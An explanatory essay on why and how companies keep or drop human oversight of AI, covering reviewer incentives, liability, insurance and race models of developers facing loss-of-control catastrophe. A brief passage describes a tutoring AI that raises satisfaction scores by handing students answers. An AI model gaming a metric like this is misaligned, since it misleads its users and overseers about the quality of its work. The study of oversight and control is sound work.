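On November 5, 2026, three of Waymo's driverless cars drove into a freeway construction zone, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). Similar incidents had happened in May. On November 11 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety", until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. Waymo said the construction-zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions. It also stopped freeway rides in its other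 markets, although the order covered only California, as Potter points out in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

The 82 percent figure covers only surface streets, so the ban doesn't contradict it. Waymo hadn't driven enough freeway miles to include them, or enough miles overall to report deaths separately. A machine can be much safer than people in measured conditions and still make foolish mistakes in others.

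The case also shows that people can exercise judgment over the cars without judging each turn or lane change. The California officials judged whether the cars should be on freeways at all, and they met the four conditions reasonably well. They had reports of the incidents and several days to consider them, they could change the company's permit, and they answer to an elected government. Moor imagined a similar technology in 1979. He thought that if computers drove more safely than people, and accidents soared whenever people overrode them, there would be a persuasive case for not letting people override them. That is a good argument against giving passengers a steering wheel, but not against letting regulators take the cars off the road.

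People can exercise judgment by deciding in advance what a machine may do, rather than approving every action, as long as someone keeps watching for signs that the decision was wrong and can reverse it. This works with cars because their failures tend to be small and visible, and California had warning before anyone was hurt. There might be no warning before a model helps someone build a biological weapon, so the person deciding whether to release it may get only one chance to judge.

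### From Weizenbaum to *Gradual Disempowerment*

People have worried about handing over decisions they ought to keep for almost as long as chatbots have existed. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a therapist by turning people's remarks into questions. He was alarmed when people confided in it. His 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason* distinguished deciding from choosing, according to Just Tech's short summary of the same name. Deciding is calculation, which a computer can do, while choosing requires judgment, which includes things like compassion that can't be calculated.

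Weizenbaum gave two reasons for keeping computers away from some tasks. The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I* quotes the milder one, that nobody yet knew how to make computers wise, so nobody should yet give them work that requires wisdom. That reason could stop applying as computers improve, but the second could not. *The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023) quotes Weizenbaum as granting that a computer might reach correct decisions in court or in psychiatry, but always "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". In *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), addressed to a fellow computer scientist who had attacked Weizenbaum's book, Weizenbaum argued that computer therapy would lead patients to see themselves as mere objects, a harm too great to accept even if their symptoms went away.

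Moor answered that Weizenbaum had confused being an outsider with being incompetent. A foreign doctor may treat a village's illnesses better than anyone who lives there, and a computer that never has an infection may still be able to treat one. MYCIN, an early medical program, could already explain its recommendations, and experts accepted 75 percent of them in a preliminary evaluation. Moor thought we should find out case by case what computers are good at, and that the only decision we should never give them is the choice of our basic goals and values. He seems right about competence, and the Waymo results support him. But his argument doesn't fully answer Weizenbaum's objection, because someone who wants another person to hear their case in court may want more than the correct verdict.

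Neither Weizenbaum nor Moor argued mainly about profit. In the 1970s, Weizenbaum mostly criticized military funding and scientists' habit of treating people like machines, and he spoke of the greed of global capitalism only late in life. Moor came closer when he briefly warned that economic incentives could stop people from asking whether a computer was competent and why they were using it.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies through competition, without any sudden takeover by AI. Economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people. In the United States, about 60 percent of national output has long gone to paying for labor, and consumers account for about 70 percent of spending. As AI replaces workers, companies and states have less reason to care what people want. Firms that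 keep strict human oversight fall behind those that hand substantial control to AI, and may eventually be unable to compete.

This claim applies to companies such as banks and shipping firms as well as AI developers. It is less certain than it sounds, because Kulveit and colleagues infer the disadvantage from the speed and low cost of AI and don't measure what oversight has cost any particular firm. Dropping oversight could cost more than keeping it where customers or regulators insist on it.

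### The argument in four premises

Applied to developers that work for profit, the argument runs:

1. Human judgment costs money and time.
2. Much of the harm it prevents would fall on people outside the company.
3. Rivals that skip it gain an advantage.
4. A for-profit company can't reliably bind itself to keep it.

Therefore, such companies will keep too little human judgment.

"Too little" here means less than a company would keep if it bore all the harm itself. The first two premises alone make this likely even for a company with no rivals, because it would pay the whole cost of checking and get only part of the benefit. The third explains why a company that cares about outsiders may still cut back, because its careful work does little good if a less careful rival takes its customers. The fourth means that promises don't solve the problem, because a later chief executive or investors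 who want their money back can undo them.

The argument doesn't require greed or bad faith, and it doesn't imply that companies will remove human judgment altogether. A developer whose agent keeps deleting customers' files will lose customers, so it has good reason to have someone investigate. If the argument is right, we should see developers drop human judgment faster where its absence would hurt strangers than where paying customers would notice it.

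The second premise applies only where human judgment prevents harm, and the radiologists and Waymo's cars show that it doesn't always do so. A company loses nothing worth keeping when it replaces people who do a task badly with a machine that does it well. The premise is most convincing for release decisions and dangerous research, where there is no long record to learn from and a mistake could hurt millions of people who never bought the product. It is weakest for routine tasks, where errors are frequent, minor and easy to trace.

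Waymo is also a partial counterexample to the other premises. It is a for-profit company, and it stopped its freeway rides in states that hadn't ordered it to. But its passengers were in the cars, the video of the highway patrol incident was public, and a regulator had just shown that it could restrict the company's permit. A frontier developer deciding how carefully to supervise an unreleased model faces none of these pressures in the same form.

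### Two conclusions

If all four premises are true, they support the modest conclusion that someone outside the company should be able to make it keep more human judgment than it would choose to. We treat many other businesses this way. Airlines work for profit and pilots are expensive, but the law requires two pilots on large passenger jets, so no airline has to worry that a rival will save money by flying with one. The outside check could be a license, an inspection, or a court that makes the company pay for harm, but the premises don't show which would work best.

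Some people draw a much stronger conclusion, that companies shouldn't build frontier AI at all. To support this, they must show that no outside check could make up for what companies leave out. One reason to think so, from Kulveit and colleagues, is that companies that got rich from AI would use their money to influence the governments that are supposed to restrain them. Inspectors might also not understand the models, or might act too late.

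Even then, it wouldn't follow that someone else should build these systems. A government laboratory also pays for human judgment, and a laboratory racing a foreign rival has its own reasons to skip it. So the strong conclusion also requires evidence that another kind of builder would be more careful, or an argument that nobody should build these systems for now.

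## What human checking costs a company, and who bears the harm when it is missing

Suppose an AI agent can update a company's payroll program for $5, while an employee who could do the work costs $50 an hour. The company will probably use the agent. Whether it also pays someone to check the update depends on what checking costs and how much of the harm from a bad update the company would bear. The first two premises cover these factors.

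Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, put both decisions into a simple model. A company automates a task if an AI system can do it for less than the wage, w. It has a person check the result only if checking costs less than a budget, B, the most that the company will spend on checking that task:

cost of checking = w × feedback time / experience

(In the Hand formula, B stood for the cost of a precaution. Here it is a limit on that cost.)

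Feedback time is how long it takes to discover a mistake. A programmer may see an error within milliseconds of running the code, while an investor may need years to learn that a start-up was a bad investment. Experience shortens feedback time because an expert can often predict a mistake's consequences.

If an expert earns $50 an hour and has an experience level of 2, and a payroll mistake takes 4 hours to show up, checking costs 50 × 4 / 2 = $100. A company with a checking budget of $60 therefore runs the agent without checking. If a new law makes the company compensate employees for payroll mistakes, and this raises its checking budget to $120, it starts checking, even though neither the agent nor the cost of checking has changed.

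As computing gets cheaper, AI systems can do more tasks for less than a worker's wage. Checking doesn't get cheaper in the same way because it takes human time, so Catalini and colleagues expect companies to automate a growing number of tasks that they can't afford to check. Some tasks are exceptions, such as mathematical proofs, which a mathematician can check without knowing how an AI system found them. The tasks most likely to go unchecked are those whose results take a long time to appear, such as corporate strategy, where an agent can produce good quarterly figures for years before anyone discovers the damage.

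The formula probably exaggerates the cost of checking slow tasks, because it counts the whole feedback time as a cost even if the expert reads the agent's work for only an hour. Catalini and colleagues justify this by saying the expert remains responsible until the outcome is known. That makes sense for a partner in an investment firm, but less for an employee who approves a document and moves on. The model also takes wages and budgets as given, and nobody has yet fitted it to data from companies.

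### How lost junior work makes checking more expensive

If AI systems take over the routine work from which beginners learn to spot mistakes, there may be fewer experts later. Catalini and colleagues describe this with a stock of experience that grows with work and practice and shrinks as people forget or retire. If conditions stay the same, it settles at:

experience = (routine work + practice) / rate of loss

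Suppose people spend 20 percent of their time on routine work, do no separate practice, and lose 10 percent of their experience a year. Their experience is 0.2 / 0.1 = 2, as in the payroll example. If agents start doing half of the routine work, people's experience gradually falls to 1, and the cost of checking rises from $100 to $200. After about four years, the cost passes the $120 budget and the company once again stops checking, even though the law still makes it pay for mistakes.

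People could keep their experience at 2 by spending a tenth of their time on simulated tasks, much as pilots train in flight simulators. But a company that pays for this may lose the people it trains to a rival, so it has a reason to leave the training to others.

Checking costs more with a more experienced person if wages rise faster than experience. If a person with twice the experience earns three times as much, checking the payroll update costs 150 × 4 / 4 = $150 instead of $100. Catalini and colleagues use this possibility to explain why companies might leave their hardest work unchecked. It also weakens their argument about junior work, because a loss of experience would then make checking cheaper, unless a shortage of experts pushed wages up. They cite evidence of falling demand for entry-level workers in occupations exposed to AI, which fits the first half of that argument but doesn't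 show that the remaining experts have become worse at checking or more expensive.

*The Institutional Window* (2026), a paper on keeping people able to take over from AI, uses a result from Singh and colleagues about how many cases people must handle themselves to keep their skill:

minimum share of cases = γ / (φπ + γ)

Here π is how often the AI fails, φ is how much people learn from its failures, and γ is how quickly their skill fades. With φ = 1 and γ = 0.1, people must handle 50 percent of cases themselves if the AI fails one time in ten, and 91 percent if it fails one time in a hundred. A better AI gives them fewer failures to learn from, so they need more practice without it. For radiology, where AI is very good, the paper puts the share of cases people must handle themselves above 90 percent. A hospital that followed this advice would save little of its radiologists' time, though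 saving time was presumably one reason it bought the AI.

### Paying people to catch rare mistakes

A company can count the hours a reviewer spends at a screen, but it can't see how carefully the reviewer is reading. Paying for correct results instead wouldn't ensure careful reading if the AI is nearly always right, because nearly all the results would be correct whether or not anyone read them.

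Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue that motivating people to oversee AI costs more as the AI becomes more reliable, a problem they call the human-AI contracting paradox. According to a summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, a company might rationally respond by delaying the AI, relying on it completely and accepting some failures, or choosing a less reliable AI that keeps people alert.

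Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. If the AI is wrong with probability p and pay rises linearly with accuracy, the pay needed to maintain any given level of effort must grow at least as fast as 1/p.

To see why, suppose a reviewer chooses an effort e between 0 and 1 and catches an AI error with probability e. The effort costs the reviewer e²/2 in time and tedium, measured in dollars, so each bit of extra care costs more than the last. The company pays a reward R for each answer that ends up correct. On average, the reviewer gains this much per task:

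R × (1 − p + pe) − e²/2

A little more effort raises the expected reward at the rate pR and raises the cost at the rate e. The reviewer therefore stops at:

e = pR

If the company wants an effort of 0.5, it must set R at 0.5/p.

| AI error rate (p) | Reward per correct answer (R) | Average pay per task | Pay per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $5 | $4.75 | $95 |
| 0.01 | $50 | $49.75 | $9,950 |
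| 0.001 | $500 | $499.75 | $999,500 |

The reviewer's effort costs 12.5 cents per task in every row. In the last row, nearly all the pay rewards the reviewer for answers the AI got right by itself. A company that pays this way would spend about $1 million to catch one error, so it would make sense to stop checking unless errors were extremely expensive.

This depends on pay never being negative. If the company could pay 50 cents a task and fine the reviewer $500 for each missed error, the reviewer would make the same effort at p = 0.001, and the fines would average only 25 cents a task. But few people would take a job in which one oversight could cost them 1,000 tasks' pay.

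Yin and colleagues also prove that more elaborate pay rules based on accuracy still cost more as errors become rarer, although the minimum cost they establish is much lower. For a reviewer who cares only about average pay, this minimum grows like the logarithm of 1/p, where p is the error rate. When p falls from 0.1 to 0.001, 1/p becomes 100 times as large, but its logarithm only triples.

The proof requires one pay rule to work at every error rate, and a company that adjusts its rule to the AI it uses can do better. At p = 0.001, it could offer $824 for a batch of 1,000 answers, paid only if all of them are correct. The reviewer would again choose an effort of 0.5 and earn about $500 per batch on average, or 50 cents a task, but would get nothing for about 39 percent of batches. The company would also need to know whether every answer was correct, and it hired the reviewer to find that out.

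Experiments support the idea that better AI makes reviewers less careful. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 resumes with the help of AI, and those with the better AI put in less effort. In an online fact-checking experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), people put in less effort when the AI gave a confident prediction. Neither result shows how much a company would have to pay to restore the lost effort, or whether that amount grows like 1/p.

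In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), bonuses for thinking about the AI's advice made people less likely to accept it blindly and improved the results they and the AI achieved together. The bonuses also made the work more mentally tiring, and people completed fewer tasks. Careful checking can therefore mean slower work for a company as well as higher pay. The bonuses sometimes led people to rely less on the AI even when it was clearly better than they were.

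Yin and colleagues assume in their model that reviewers know exactly how often the AI fails, but real reviewers have to guess. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) studies how wrong guesses affect reviewers' effort. Someone who believes a new system is nearly perfect may stop reading its answers carefully even if it still makes many mistakes.

### Planting errors

A company can use planted errors to motivate reviewers as well as to test them, as Yin and colleagues propose. Suppose a randomly chosen 5 percent of tasks contain a planted error, and the company pays a $10 bonus each time the reviewer corrects one. Since the reviewer doesn't know which tasks contain planted errors, effort on any task has a 5 percent chance of mattering:

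e = 0.05 × $10 = 0.5

The AI's error rate no longer appears in the formula, so the same bonus works whether the AI fails one time in ten or one time in a million. The reviewer corrects half the planted errors, so the bonuses average 25 cents a task. At an error rate of p = 0.001, the bonuses come to $500 for each real error caught, instead of about $1 million. The company also has to pay the reviewer a basic wage and prepare the planted errors, but neither cost has to grow as the AI improves.

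The method fails if reviewers can recognize the planted errors and save their effort for those. Yin and colleagues suggest using the AI's own past mistakes, which look natural but may be in short supply. A company can also alter correct answers, which is easier to do in large numbers but may leave a recognizable pattern. In the paper's computer experiments with survey and protein data, the full method, which also chose which items people should label, cost about 70 to 80 percent less than other methods for the same precision. But the researchers calculated reviewers' effort from the formula instead of observing real reviewers, so the experiments can't show how quickly people would learn to spot the planted errors.

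A company can also plant only mistakes that someone has already thought of. That is good enough for catching payroll errors, but someone deciding whether to release an unprecedented model may have to notice a danger that no one has anticipated. A bonus for finding known kinds of mistakes could draw attention away from that danger.

Cachon told Wharton Human AI Research that anything that makes inspection quicker also helps. A company could give reviewers AI tools for auditing other AI systems, or choose AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so people know where to look. It could go further and let a second AI system do all the checking, which gets cheaper as computing does. But Catalini and colleagues warn that a checker built like the system it checks will tend to miss the same errors, while the company records everything as having passed inspection.

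The first premise is therefore true, but it doesn't follow that checking must become unaffordable as AI improves. A company that designs the work well can keep the cost of catching familiar mistakes modest. The premise is stronger for rare and unfamiliar dangers, because checking for them takes scarce experts, who have few examples to practice on.

### When strangers bear the harm

Suppose a company uses planted errors and can catch each real error for $500. An uncaught error does $10,000 of damage, of which $200 falls on the company and $9,800 on people who never bought anything from it. Catching the error is worthwhile for society as a whole, but the company would spend $500 to save $200, so it doesn't check.

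Economists call the $9,800 an externality, a cost of someone's activity that falls on others and doesn't appear in that person's accounts. The usual example is factory smoke, but unchecked AI work can be harder to spot than smoke because it can look exactly like good work. Catalini and colleagues describe a tutoring program that keeps students happy by handing them the answers. Satisfaction scores go up, the company makes money, and the students learn less than they think.

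In this model, each company checks until a little more checking would cost as much as the company's own share of the harm prevented. As that share falls toward zero, so does the checking. Companies also learn things that are useful to others, such as how a type of agent tends to fail, but they have little reason to pay for checking that benefits others.

An externality doesn't always mean that a company should check more. If the only available method cost $1 million per error caught, using it on errors that do $10,000 of damage would be wasteful, whoever suffered the damage. The second premise depends on cases where checking is worth the cost for society as a whole but not for the company. In the $500 example, the company would start checking once it expected to pay for just over 3 percent of the outside harm. When checking is cheap, even weak pressure from customers, courts or insurers could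 be enough to make a company do it.

### Customers

A company that causes harm can lose customers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that sells access to its AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a customer-service chatbot. If the chatbot gives someone bad legal advice about canceling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. In Tsoy's model, the developer first decides how much to invest in safety training, then bargains with each firm over the price. The firms add their own safety training and compete for customers.

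Competition generally makes these agencies invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profits. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals. The industry gains nothing when a customer moves from one agency to another, so agencies that planned together would spend less on safety.

If five firms sell moderately similar products (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1) and doubling the safety data halves the cost of accidents, a rough calculation with Tsoy's formulas finds that competition leads to about 53 percent more safety training than would maximize industry profit. This is good evidence, at least within the model, that competition does not always reduce care.

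But the amount of safety that maximizes an industry's profit is a low standard. If we also count what consumers gain from using the products, the same five firms invest about 3 percent too little in safety. If there were more firms or their products were more similar, they could invest too much by this measure. The measure leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to consumers, which Tsoy considers in an appendix.

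The developer may invest too little because it doesn't receive the full benefit. Suppose bargaining gives it half the benefit, and doubling the benefit to the firms takes four times as much general safety data. The developer then collects only a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry. The firms make up the difference with their own training, but at a higher cost. They would be willing to pay the developer to do more if they could act together, but each negotiates separately.

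Tsoy's model assumes a single developer that isn't legally liable for accidents, so the firms that use its AI pay for whatever goes wrong. Tsoy reports similar results in an extension where the developer is liable. The model covers ordinary errors such as toxic language and bad advice, but not catastrophic risks or races between developers.

These limits matter for the second premise. A travel agency has good reason to test whether a chatbot will insult its customers. It has almost no reason to pay for tests of whether the underlying model could help someone make a biological weapon, since no customer will book elsewhere over the result. Tsoy's result fits the prediction that companies will take more care where paying customers would notice a lack of it.

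Customers must also be able to tell careful companies from careless ones. Catalini and colleagues worry about what economists call a market for lemons, after the slang for a bad used car. If buyers can't tell a well-checked agent from an unchecked one, they won't pay more for it, and the company that checked it loses money. A developer could prove that it is careful by letting outsiders inspect its work, but only if buyers trust the inspectors.

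### Courts

Courts can make a company pay for harm to strangers, whereas its customers have little reason to do so. In Catalini and colleagues' model, this liability raises the budget for checking, as it did in the payroll example. The effect grows with the number of agents, because a liable company that runs a million agents has more to lose than one that runs a hundred.

When an AI's prediction harms a third party, a court has to decide whether the developer or the business using the AI should pay. The developer determines how accurate the AI is, while the business can decide how far to rely on the AI's answers. Obidzinski and Oytana (2025), in *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, model how to divide liability between them. If only the business pays, the developer bears the cost of a mistake only indirectly, for example through the price it can charge. The business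 has less reason to question a doubtful answer if the developer alone is liable.

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) finds that making the business that operates an AI system liable can be desirable only if it leads that business to monitor the system. The contracting paradox makes this condition hard to meet, because a business that has to spend $1 million to catch an error would rather pay $10,000 in damages each time. The paper also finds that the best rule may change as the technology develops. Both papers are theoretical, so they don't measure how much checking companies add when they face lawsuits.

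Liability is also limited by what a company is worth. In the earlier example, a company worth $50 billion causes $5 trillion in damage. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of this, and a careful review before release would eliminate that risk. The review is worth $5 billion to society but only $50 million to the company's owners, who can lose at most $50 billion. If it costs $200 million and delays a product, a company that cares only about profit will skip it, even if courts work perfectly.

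### Insurers

Insurance could give a company a reason to be careful before anything goes wrong. An insurer might charge a developer less if it keeps good records of what its agents do and regularly tests its reviewers with planted errors. Checking would then save the developer money this year, as well as perhaps preventing a lawsuit in ten years. Catalini and colleagues suggest requiring insurance for commercial agents above a certain level of autonomy, or making their owners set aside capital in proportion to the risk.

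Insurers need to know how often things go wrong, and for frontier AI they have little evidence. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes evidence about the risks as slow to emerge and difficult to assess. An insurer that can't tell a careful developer from a careless one has to charge them about the same, which removes much of the reward for being careful. Catalini and colleagues therefore want regulators to require standard incident reports and records that an auditor can check, so that insurers can use them to set prices.

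They also accept that private insurers may be unable to cover the wider damage from very advanced systems. Insurance works best when losses, such as those from payroll errors or bad travel advice, are fairly frequent, limited in size and independent of each other, so that many customers' premiums can pay for a few customers' accidents. If one widely used model fails everywhere at once, all the claims arrive together. An insurer with $50 billion would then go bankrupt along with the developer. Because it could lose no more than its $50 billion, it too would have little financial reason to insist on preventing the other $4.9 trillion of damage.

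## How competition between developers affects their care

A developer willing to pay for a month of careful review before a release might still skip it, because a rival could use that month to get ahead. This worry underlies the third premise, that rivals who leave out human judgment gain an advantage. Most research on it uses simple mathematical models of races, in which "care" means any precaution that slows a developer down. Human judgment usually counts as care in this sense, since people need time to read test results and argue about them.

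### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a level of care between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its care, and the highest score wins. The winner's care is also the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster.

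A team gets 1 if it builds a working AI and 0 if there is a disaster. What it gets when a rival succeeds depends on "enmity". At full enmity, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Suppose two such teams have capabilities between 0 and 1, and each can take full care or cut its care to 0.75. Their average payoffs are:

| | B takes full care | B cuts care |
|---|---|---|
| A takes full care | A 0.50, B 0.50 | A 0.28, B 0.54 |
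| A cuts care | A 0.54, B 0.28 | A 0.375, B 0.375 |

If B is careful, A does better by cutting back on care, because it wins 72 percent of races instead of half, even though its AI then fails a quarter of the time. If B cuts back, A still does better by cutting back too. B is in the same position, so both cut back. Each then gets 0.375 instead of the 0.50 it would get if both were careful, and the chance of disaster rises from zero to 25 percent.

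They also have no reason to stop at 0.75. If nobody knows how capable any team is, the teams keep cutting until:

care = µ / (e × n)

Here µ is the maximum capability, e is enmity (from 0 to 1) and n is the number of teams. If the result is above 1, everyone takes full care. The two teams in the table have a care level of 0.5 and a 50 percent chance of disaster. Five teams would have a care level of 0.2 and an 80 percent chance of disaster. Halving the enmity between the first two teams would bring them back to full care.

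This race becomes more dangerous when the teams know more about their capabilities. The chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent when each of the two teams knows its own capability, because a team that knows it is weak will take more risks. If capability matters twice as much (µ = 2), the chance of disaster is zero when neither team knows any capabilities, 33 percent when each knows only its own, and 42 percent when both know each other's as well.

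All this assumes that taking care slows developers down. In Tsoy's model of travel agencies and their chatbots, care attracted customers, and competition increased it. Armstrong and colleagues also assume that a single winner takes everything, whereas real developers sell similar products side by side. So the table shows how a race could reduce every developer's care, but not how strong the effect is.

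### Three developers and a common rule

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to quantify how competition affects developers' care. It models three developers during what Gan calls the takeoff period, which runs from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Safety research gets 5 percent, and the rest goes to serving customers. A catastrophe at any one of the companies wipes out the value of all three.

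Slower development gives safety research time to build up. In the model, a year of this research cuts the danger at every later stage by 64 percent. But a slower developer also has dangerous systems in use for more months and earns its profits later. It will accept another month of delay only if the delay reduces the danger enough, and Gan calculates the required reduction in three steps.

1. *One rule sets the same pace for everyone.* The rule aims at the highest combined profits. Someone will win the market whatever the pace, so the only cost of another month is that the profits come a month later. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, a month's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the danger by 0.25 percent.
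2. *Each developer chooses its own pace.* One that slows down alone removes only its own third of the danger but bears the whole cost of its delay. It therefore wants three times as much in return, or 0.75 percent.
3. *Arriving early helps to win a prize.* The prize is commercial leadership. A one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds against each rival by 2.5, and the fear of losing the prize adds another 7.5 percent.

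As a formula:

required cut in danger = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π = 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25%

To accept a month's delay, a racing developer demands 33 times as much added safety as the common rule requires. This figure depends on the number of developers (N), the monthly discount rate (r), how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning the prize (κ), and the prize's share of everything the companies stand to gain (π).

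| Situation | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They compete for the prize, but each counts the full danger of its own research | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| They choose separately, but speed doesn't help to win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

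(Gan doesn't give the 37 months, but they follow from the paper's formula for arrival dates.)

How much of the danger comes from the contest for the prize depends on whether the contest is removed before or after developers' neglect of the danger. The two causes multiply each other, because a developer that ignores two thirds of the danger is three times as willing to gamble for the prize. In the table, ending the contest first lowers the risk from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the improvement that a common rule would bring. If developers already counted the full danger of their research, the risk would be 33 percent, and ending the contest would supply only the last 39 percent of the improvement. The average of the two shares is 65 percent.

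The risk rises as more developers compete. Two developers would devote 11 percent of their computing power to capability and face a 53 percent risk, while four or five would devote as much as they could and face an 81 percent risk. These figures assume that the total danger at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of developers. If each new developer instead adds its own danger, developers may slow down a little as more join, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

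One developer's restraint helps much less than a rule for all. If one of the three drops to the pace of the common rule, the others slow only from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction the rule would achieve. Requiring every developer to put 25 percent of its computing power into safety, without a speed limit, is also disappointing, because they would race faster and the risk would still be 54 percent. With the common rule as well, it would be 4.1 percent. The White House accord of September 2026 asks for audits but doesn't limit speed, so it wouldn't slow the race in this model.

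The model's most surprising result is that developers would all slow to the pace of the common rule if each published its research findings immediately. Nobody could get ahead, and a developer that slowed down would delay everyone equally, so its trade-off between danger and delay would match the rule's. Gan points out that real publication is late and incomplete, and also reaches foreign rivals. The model also leaves out people who would use the published findings to do deliberate harm, because the catastrophe it covers is a loss of control over AI.

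Gan assumes the 18 months and the 75 percent, which come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing developers spend half their computing power on capability, and then chooses the strength of competition that would make them do so. So the calculation shows how fierce competition would have to be to explain such a race. It is not a forecast, and it can't show that developers are in such a race.

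The results vary considerably with the inputs. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent, a common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent, and the contest explains an average of 44 percent of the improvement instead of 65 percent. If the risk is below about 12 percent, no contest is fierce enough to produce the assumed race. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the risk were 5 to 10 percent, but those researchers weren't asked to assume a race at full speed.

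The common rule is also close to a total halt, since it leaves 0.06 percent of computing power for capability research for almost six years. It is hard to imagine a government keeping that up. If the rule is allowed to delay the end of the takeoff by at most a year, the lowest risk it can achieve is 47 percent.

### When rivals hold back by themselves

A promise to go slowly would fail in Gan's model, partly because each developer chooses its pace once and can't respond if another breaks the promise. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two companies can watch each other and change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances steadily, but more slowly than a company at top speed. Whenever the leading company is ahead of safety knowledge, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

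What happens depends on how the risk compares with two cutoffs:

lower cutoff = (1 − g) × (α − β)

upper cutoff = (1 − g) × α

Here g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of top speed, α is how fast a company's own development raises its profit, and β is how fast its rival's development lowers it. Suppose a company developing at top speed raises its own profit by 10 percent a year and lowers its rival's by 5 percent, and safety advances at half that speed. If the risk is the same whenever the leader is ahead of safety, the cutoffs are 2.5 and 5 percent a year.

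- *Below 2.5 percent, the companies race.* Racing earns both of them more than restraint, even allowing for the risk of disaster.
- *Between 2.5 and 5 percent, they may race or hold back.* Both earn more if they keep to the speed of safety, and each is willing to do so if the other does. But a company that holds back against a rival that never will loses ground and stays in danger anyway, because the danger depends on the most advanced model.
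- *Above 5 percent, permanent racing breaks down.* Even against a rival that never slows, a leader does better by holding back for a while.

In the middle range, the outcome depends on what the companies expect of each other, and the gain from racing can be small. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, a leader facing a relentless rival gets 0.3448 if it races and 0.3396 if it first lets the rival catch up, a difference of 1.5 percent. A company that isn't sure its rival is relentless might reasonably risk letting it catch up.

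This is a real objection to the third premise, because it shows that companies seeking only profit can restrain each other without a government. But the companies in the model count only the danger to their profits. In the example above, a 2 percent yearly risk of disaster counts as "low", and both companies would accept it, although it adds up to 33 percent over 20 years. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if companies also counted the losses to society.

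Restraint is also harder to maintain when companies can hide the models they have built. Fudenberg and Koh add a lag between building a model and releasing it, during which the rival can't see the model. If the lag is six months and developing safely means working at half of top speed, a company that secretly starts racing can build up a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival notices. In the middle range, restraint lasts only if the lag is short enough.

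How short the lag must be to preserve restraint depends heavily on the risk. In the same example, with a discount rate of 8 percent, a lag of more than nine months ends restraint if the yearly risk is 2.6 percent, but if the risk is 4 percent, the lag would have to reach 15 years. Secrecy matters most where the companies only just prefer restraint. Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting outside evaluators follow a developer's internal progress, so that its rivals don't have to wait for a release. California's law wouldn't achieve this, because developers report on their internal use to the state in confidence.

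This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that every team in a race became less careful when the teams knew where they stood. The results differ because those teams choose their level of care only once, so a team that learns it is behind can only gamble. Fudenberg and Koh's companies can respond to a rival's acceleration by speeding up too, and the threat of that response discourages cheating. The second account fits developers better because they make new decisions every month, but it applies only if they can see what their rivals are doing. That is harder with half a dozen developers than with two.

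### A race in the laboratory

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played an online race in pairs, each acting as a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately, 2.4 instead of 1 if the other player chose Safe, and 2 instead of 0.6 if the other player chose Unsafe.

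Once five rounds had been played, the game had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so games lasted about nine rounds on average. The player in front at the end won 100 points, and players who tied shared them. The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The risk of a setback was proportional to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

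The results supported neither of the researchers' two preregistered hypotheses. People chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent, and their general attitude to risk, measured beforehand, didn't predict their choices.

The scoring may explain part of this. If two players both choose Safe for nine rounds, they get 59 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe just once, that player wins the whole prize, with only a 6.7 percent risk of a setback when the maximum risk is 60 percent. That player's average payoff is 103 points, and it is still 99 when the maximum is 90 percent. Because one Unsafe choice is enough to win the race, the danger of choosing it many times matters little.

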